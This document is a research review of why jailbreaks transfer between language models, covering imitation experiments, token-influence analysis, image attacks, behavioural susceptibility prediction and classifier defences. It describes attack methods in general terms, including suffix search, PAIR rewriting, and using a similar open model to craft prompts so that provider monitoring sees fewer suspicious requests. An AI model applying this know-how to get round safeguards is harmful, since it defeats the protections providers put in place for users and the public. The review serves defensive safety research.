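A correlation can't show that similarity causes transfer, so Angell and colleagues trained one model to imitate another's answers to harmless instructions only. They did this for three pairs of models from different families. Similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42 in one pair (from about 44 shared neighbours in 100 to about 59) and by 0.10 to 0.12 in the other two.

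Transfer from the imitating model to the imitated one increased in all three pairs. The researchers measured it by taking the jailbreaks whose strength on the imitating model was above a threshold and averaging their success on the imitated one. The increase held at every threshold they tried. It was largest for the largest pair, and Angell described it as marginal for the smaller models.

Training the source model to imitate the target did not change the target, so none of the 10,329 prompts became more effective against it. The training only changed which prompts counted as strong on the source, which made the source a better guide to what works on the target. Suppose four jailbreaks have success scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 and 0 on the target. If the ones scoring 0.9, 0.1 and 0 are strong on the source before training, the measured transfer is their average, 0.33. If only the ones scoring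 0.9 and 0.8 are strong on the source afterwards, it rises to 0.85.

Becoming more like another model can remove a model's weaknesses as well as add to them. In one example from Angell's talk, a well-known persona jailbreak worked very well on Qwen 2.5 7B, with an average strength of almost 0.9, but hardly at all on Llama 3.1 8B. After Qwen learned to imitate Llama's harmless answers, it began to refuse the jailbreak too. These refusals would have raised measured transfer, because a jailbreak that works only on the source model lowers it.

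The researchers also searched for suffixes on each source model, separately before and after it imitated the target. The suffixes found after imitation worked better on the target than those found before. This is stronger evidence that similarity helps a jailbreak transfer, although it covers only one kind of attack.

It is still unclear what Qwen learned from imitating Llama. A model trained on another's answers may pick up its style and caution as well as its way of representing text. Someone at the talk suggested that any extra training might have made Qwen more robust, whichever model it imitated. Angell replied that the evidence wasn't enough to tell which explanation was right. Repeating the test with Qwen imitating Gemma instead would help. If transfer to Llama rose just as much, similarity to Llama could not be the reason.

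### Attention to the harmful words

According to Lin and colleagues, a safety-trained model refuses a harmful request because it gives great weight to the words that carry the harmful intent. A jailbreak adds text that shifts weight away from those words. If a search has fitted that text too closely to the source model, the text doesn't have the same effect on a different model, so the jailbreak fails to transfer and the second model refuses.

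To measure this weight, they had a model complete a sentence about a request's intent, then removed the request's tokens one at a time and recorded how much the model's predictions changed. This measure of influence is distinct from the attention components inside the network. The table shows each part's share of the total influence for a request about building a bomb, with the chat version of Llama 2 7B as the source and Llama 2 13B as the target.

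| Part of the prompt | Source, plain request | Source, with suffix | Target, with suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| "bomb" | 37% | 7% | 12% |
| "build" | 21% | 8% | 14% |
| "how" | 16% | 7% | 14% |
| "to" | 14% | 8% | 13% |
| "a" | 12% | 7% | 12% |
| Suffix | – | 63% | 35% |

In a Llama 2 model without safety training, all five words of the plain request had about equal influence, between 19% and 22% each. Safety training therefore seems to have raised the influence of the harmful words. The suffix cancelled that effect on the source model, but its share of the influence was much smaller on the target model. The text added by PAIR, the repeated-rewriting attack, also had a smaller share on the target, 43% compared with 67% on the source.

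The figures support the claim that the added text loses influence on another model, but they give weaker support to the claim that the target focuses on the harmful words again. With the suffix attached, "bomb" had no more influence on the target than "a", and "build" had no more than "how". All five words gained share because the suffix lost influence, so something other than a renewed focus on the harmful words may have caused the refusal. These shares come from a single request.

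Lin and colleagues offer more evidence that the added text is fragile. When they swapped the two halves of the suffix, its influence on the source model fell from 63% to 40%. Swapping the text before and after the request in the PAIR prompt lowered that text's share from 67% to 49%. The order of the tokens therefore matters, but it also matters in ordinary sentences, so these results are only weak evidence that the added text is closely fitted to one model's parameters.

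The comparison across targets is more persuasive. The suffixes' success rates ranged from 1.4% to 96.1%, while PAIR's stayed between 56.2% and 85.6% on the same 520 requests. PAIR's steadier results fit the expectation that a method that produces readable text should depend less on one model's quirks. However, the judge checked only for refusal phrases. A separate model gave PAIR's answers average harmfulness scores between 1.5 and 2.4 on a scale from 1 to 5, so many of the answers counted as successes probably contained little harmful content.

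Lin and colleagues then designed an attack meant to depend less on the source model. By the same judge, it worked on at least 93% of those requests against each of the six targets. When success also required GPT-4 to judge the answer harmful, the rate against GPT-4 fell from 97.7% to 63.6%. That is still high for a transferred attack, and it fits their explanation. But the attack differs from the others in several ways, such as adding no long text to the request, so its success can't show that reduced overfitting was the cause.

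### Where the two accounts agree

Both accounts imply that a jailbreak transfers when it has the same effect inside the target model as inside the source model. Angell and colleagues looked for this shared effect by studying the models, and Lin and colleagues by studying the jailbreak. Under either account, a suffix that exploits a peculiarity of one model should fail on a dissimilar model, and a persona written in plain English should be more likely to transfer.

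Angell and colleagues found that stronger jailbreaks transfer more often, while Lin and colleagues' account suggests that continuing to optimise a jailbreak on the source model may make it transfer less. These findings seem to conflict, probably because the two groups studied different jailbreaks. Most of Angell and colleagues' evidence comes from a fixed set that nobody had optimised on the 20 models, so the strong jailbreaks in it are mainly those that work well in general. A suffix optimised on one model can be just as strong there by exploiting that model's parameters.

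Saving a suffix at several stages of a search and trying each version on other models could show whether overfitting limits transfer. If it does, success on the other models should rise at first and then fall, while success on the source model keeps rising.

Weak suffixes could also explain some of Lin and colleagues' transfer failures. Their searches averaged 495 queries, with a limit of 500 steps, so many may have reached the limit without finding a suffix that worked reliably on the source model. In that case, poor transfer to Llama 2 13B would be expected under both accounts, but for different reasons. The high success on the Mistral model would then be due more to that model's weak refusals than to the suffixes.

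*Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2026) offers some support for a mechanism that both accounts could share. It extracted a direction in a model's activations from one class of jailbreaks and used it to make other, very different classes less effective. It also found that effective jailbreaks noticeably reduced the model's internal signal that a prompt is harmful. If many jailbreaks suppress this signal, and similar models represent it in similar ways, we would expect jailbreaks to transfer between those models. But this can't be the only mechanism, since Zhao and colleagues found jailbreaks that lowered the refusal signal and left the harmfulness signal in place.

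### Why images may transfer less easily than text

Whether a bypass transfers may also depend on where it acts. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) distinguishes attacks on the input, which every model receives in the same form, from attacks on a model's internal representations. Attacks on the input can transfer readily, but attacks on representations should transfer only if the two models arrange their representations in the same way.

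The paper proves the point for a simple case in which two networks compute the same function through different internal steps. An invented example shows why. Network A receives two numbers, stores them in order and outputs the first. Network B stores them in reverse order and outputs the second stored number. Both networks always output the first input number, so adding 1 to that input raises both outputs by 1. But adding 1 to the first stored number raises only A's output, because B outputs the second stored number.

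The same paper reports that attacks on internal representations jailbroke the language models they were built for and failed on others. A later version, *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, applies the idea to images. Text reaches a language model as discrete tokens, but an image first passes through a connector learned separately for each vision-language model. Changing an image's pixels is therefore more like changing the model's internal representation directly.

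This fits Schaeffer and colleagues' finding that image jailbreaks transferred only to near-copies of the source model. This could also explain why one model resisted the jailbreaks despite having the same components as related models, since its different training may have given it a different connector.

The high rates that Zhang and colleagues reported for FORCE are harder to explain, because it apparently used no information about its targets. The 2025 paper found that attacks on representations can transfer between vision-language models whose representations are sufficiently aligned after the connector. The representations of newer models may have become more aligned, though nobody seems to have measured this for the models Zhang and colleagues tested.

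### Predicting susceptibility from behaviour

In *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, Helm, Liu and Yang (2026) compared each model's answers with those of models already tested to predict how easily it could be jailbroken. Unlike comparing activations, this method doesn't require access to a model's parameters. The study covered 82 models from 24 providers, including proprietary ones such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

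They sent the same test prompts, or probes, to every model and used a separate program to turn each answer into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. If d₁, …, dₘ are the distances between two models' answers to m probes, the distance between the models is:

D = √[(d₁² + d₂² + … + dₘ²) / m]

If two probes give distances of 0.3 and 0.4, D is about 0.35. The researchers used these distances to place the models on an eight-dimensional map, and estimated a new model's attack success rate from its position.

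The prediction test used the 79 models with complete answers. The researchers split them at random 200 times into 50 models with known success rates and 29 to predict, and each time tried to identify the most susceptible quarter. The true rates came from 2,622 probes. They scored the predictions with the AUPRC, which summarises what share of the flagged models are truly susceptible as the tester flags more. A perfect method scores 1 and random guessing scores about 0.25.

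With 50 probes, the best-known result was an AUPRC of 0.94. That score combines the model's position on the map with its measured success rate on the same 50 probes, with 84% of the weight on the measured rate. The position alone scored 0.87. Much of the accuracy therefore comes from testing the new model directly. The map is more useful when there are very few probes; with five, the position scored 0.67 and the measured rate 0.59.

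Harmless probes predicted susceptibility about as well as a typical category of harmful ones. This agrees with Angell and colleagues' finding that similarity on harmless prompts is related to transfer, and suggests susceptibility is part of a model's general behaviour. A tester could therefore screen a model without sending it anything dangerous.

Defences followed a similar pattern. Helm and colleagues placed an example of a refusal before each prompt, choosing the example that worked best on one model. That example tended to be more effective on models close to that one on the map. Using the example from the nearest model cut the attack success rate by 32.7 percentage points, compared with 28.6 for one from a model by the same provider, so similar behaviour predicted transfer better than a shared provider did. The defences also lowered the share of harmless prompts answered, from 73% to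 41% in the models for which the researchers had chosen the examples.

None of this predicts whether a particular jailbreak will transfer. Two models could each be vulnerable to 40% of attacks without sharing a single successful one. The study also used single messages taken from the ends of longer attack conversations, so it doesn't show whether the map would predict susceptibility to a real multi-turn attack.

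### Shared training data and refusal training

Models in the same family often learn from the same data or from one another's outputs, as Angell acknowledged. Shared data could make two models represent text similarly and also leave the same gaps in their safety training, in which case similar representations would predict transfer without causing it.

*One Leak Away* (2025) suggests that fine-tuned models inherit some weaknesses from the model they started from. The paper looked at models that developers had fine-tuned from Llama 2 7B and used only the original model's activations to predict which jailbreaks would transfer to a fine-tuned version left out of the analysis. From about the fifteenth layer onwards, the predictions were right about 75% of the time or more. The significance of that accuracy depends on how many jailbreaks transferred. For example, if 70% did, always guessing "yes"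 would be right 70% of the time.

The imitation experiment is the best evidence against a common cause as the full explanation, because it changed how similar models from different families were, but shared gaps in safety training could still be part of it. Angell and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks exploit a deeper flaw in how models represent text, and that safety training's failure to cover unfamiliar inputs (mismatched generalisation) doesn't fully explain them. This conclusion goes further than the evidence, because if several developers train on similar refusals of similar requests, mismatched generalisation alone would leave their models with many of the same gaps.

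Similarity alone also can't be enough for a jailbreak to transfer. Someone at Angell's talk gave the example of a Llama model before and after refusal training. The two versions would have almost the same representations of harmless prompts but completely different refusals. Angell agreed that such a counterexample was possible. All 20 models in the study had received safety training, so it did not test this case. The finding that similar models share jailbreaks may hold only for models that refuse about equally well.

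Helm and colleagues found a comparable effect without any retraining. They gave one small Gemma model 100 different system prompts, and the success rate of attacks on it ranged from 22.1% to 79.6% depending on the prompt. A jailbreak that works on one company's copy of an open model may therefore fail on another company's copy because the two use different system prompts.

Both studies are also limited by the models they used. All 20 in Angell and colleagues' study came out in 2024, handle only text and belong to three families, and the largest has 70 billion parameters. Lin and colleagues tested GPT-4 and o1-preview, but could measure influence only on open models. Neither group measured similarity between an open model and a current closed one, the pair that matters most to someone preparing an attack in private.

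### If models become more alike and their classifiers don't

Angell and colleagues took their similarity measure from Huh and colleagues, who proposed in 2024 that models trained on different data are converging on similar representations. If that continues, and if similarity does cause transfer, jailbreaks should move more easily from one language model to another. Whether they work on finished products would depend increasingly on the classifiers around those models. In simplified form:

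chance of transfer = chance of passing the classifiers × chance that the model then complies

Suppose that as two models become more similar, the chance that one complies with a jailbreak developed on the other doubles from 30% to 60%. If the target model's classifiers let half of such jailbreaks through, the chance of transfer rises from 15% to 30%. If they let through only 5%, it rises from 1.5% to 3%. A test of the product with the stricter classifiers would show little change, even though the underlying model had become twice as likely to comply with transferred jailbreaks.

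An attacker could also use a similar open model to search for wording that makes the target model comply, and query the live product only to get past its classifiers. The target's developer cannot observe the work on the open model, so account monitoring would have fewer suspicious requests to detect. The attacker would still have to find a single wording that both gets past the classifiers and makes the model comply.

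Angell and colleagues recommend that developers put more effort into external classifiers, but how much these help depends on the attack and on whether the attacker adapts to them. When Lin and colleagues put the classifier Llama Guard 3 in front of Llama 2 13B, the success rate of their own attack fell from 100% to 11.2%. It rose to 60.7% when they designed the attack with the classifier in mind. The classifier reduced the success rate of another attack, PAIR, only from 56.2% to 51.1%, even though nobody had adapted PAIR to it.

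Classifiers may also become more alike. Many are language models, and developers may train them on similar examples of harmful requests. If several companies used the same open classifier, a disguised request that got past it in one product would probably get past it in the others.
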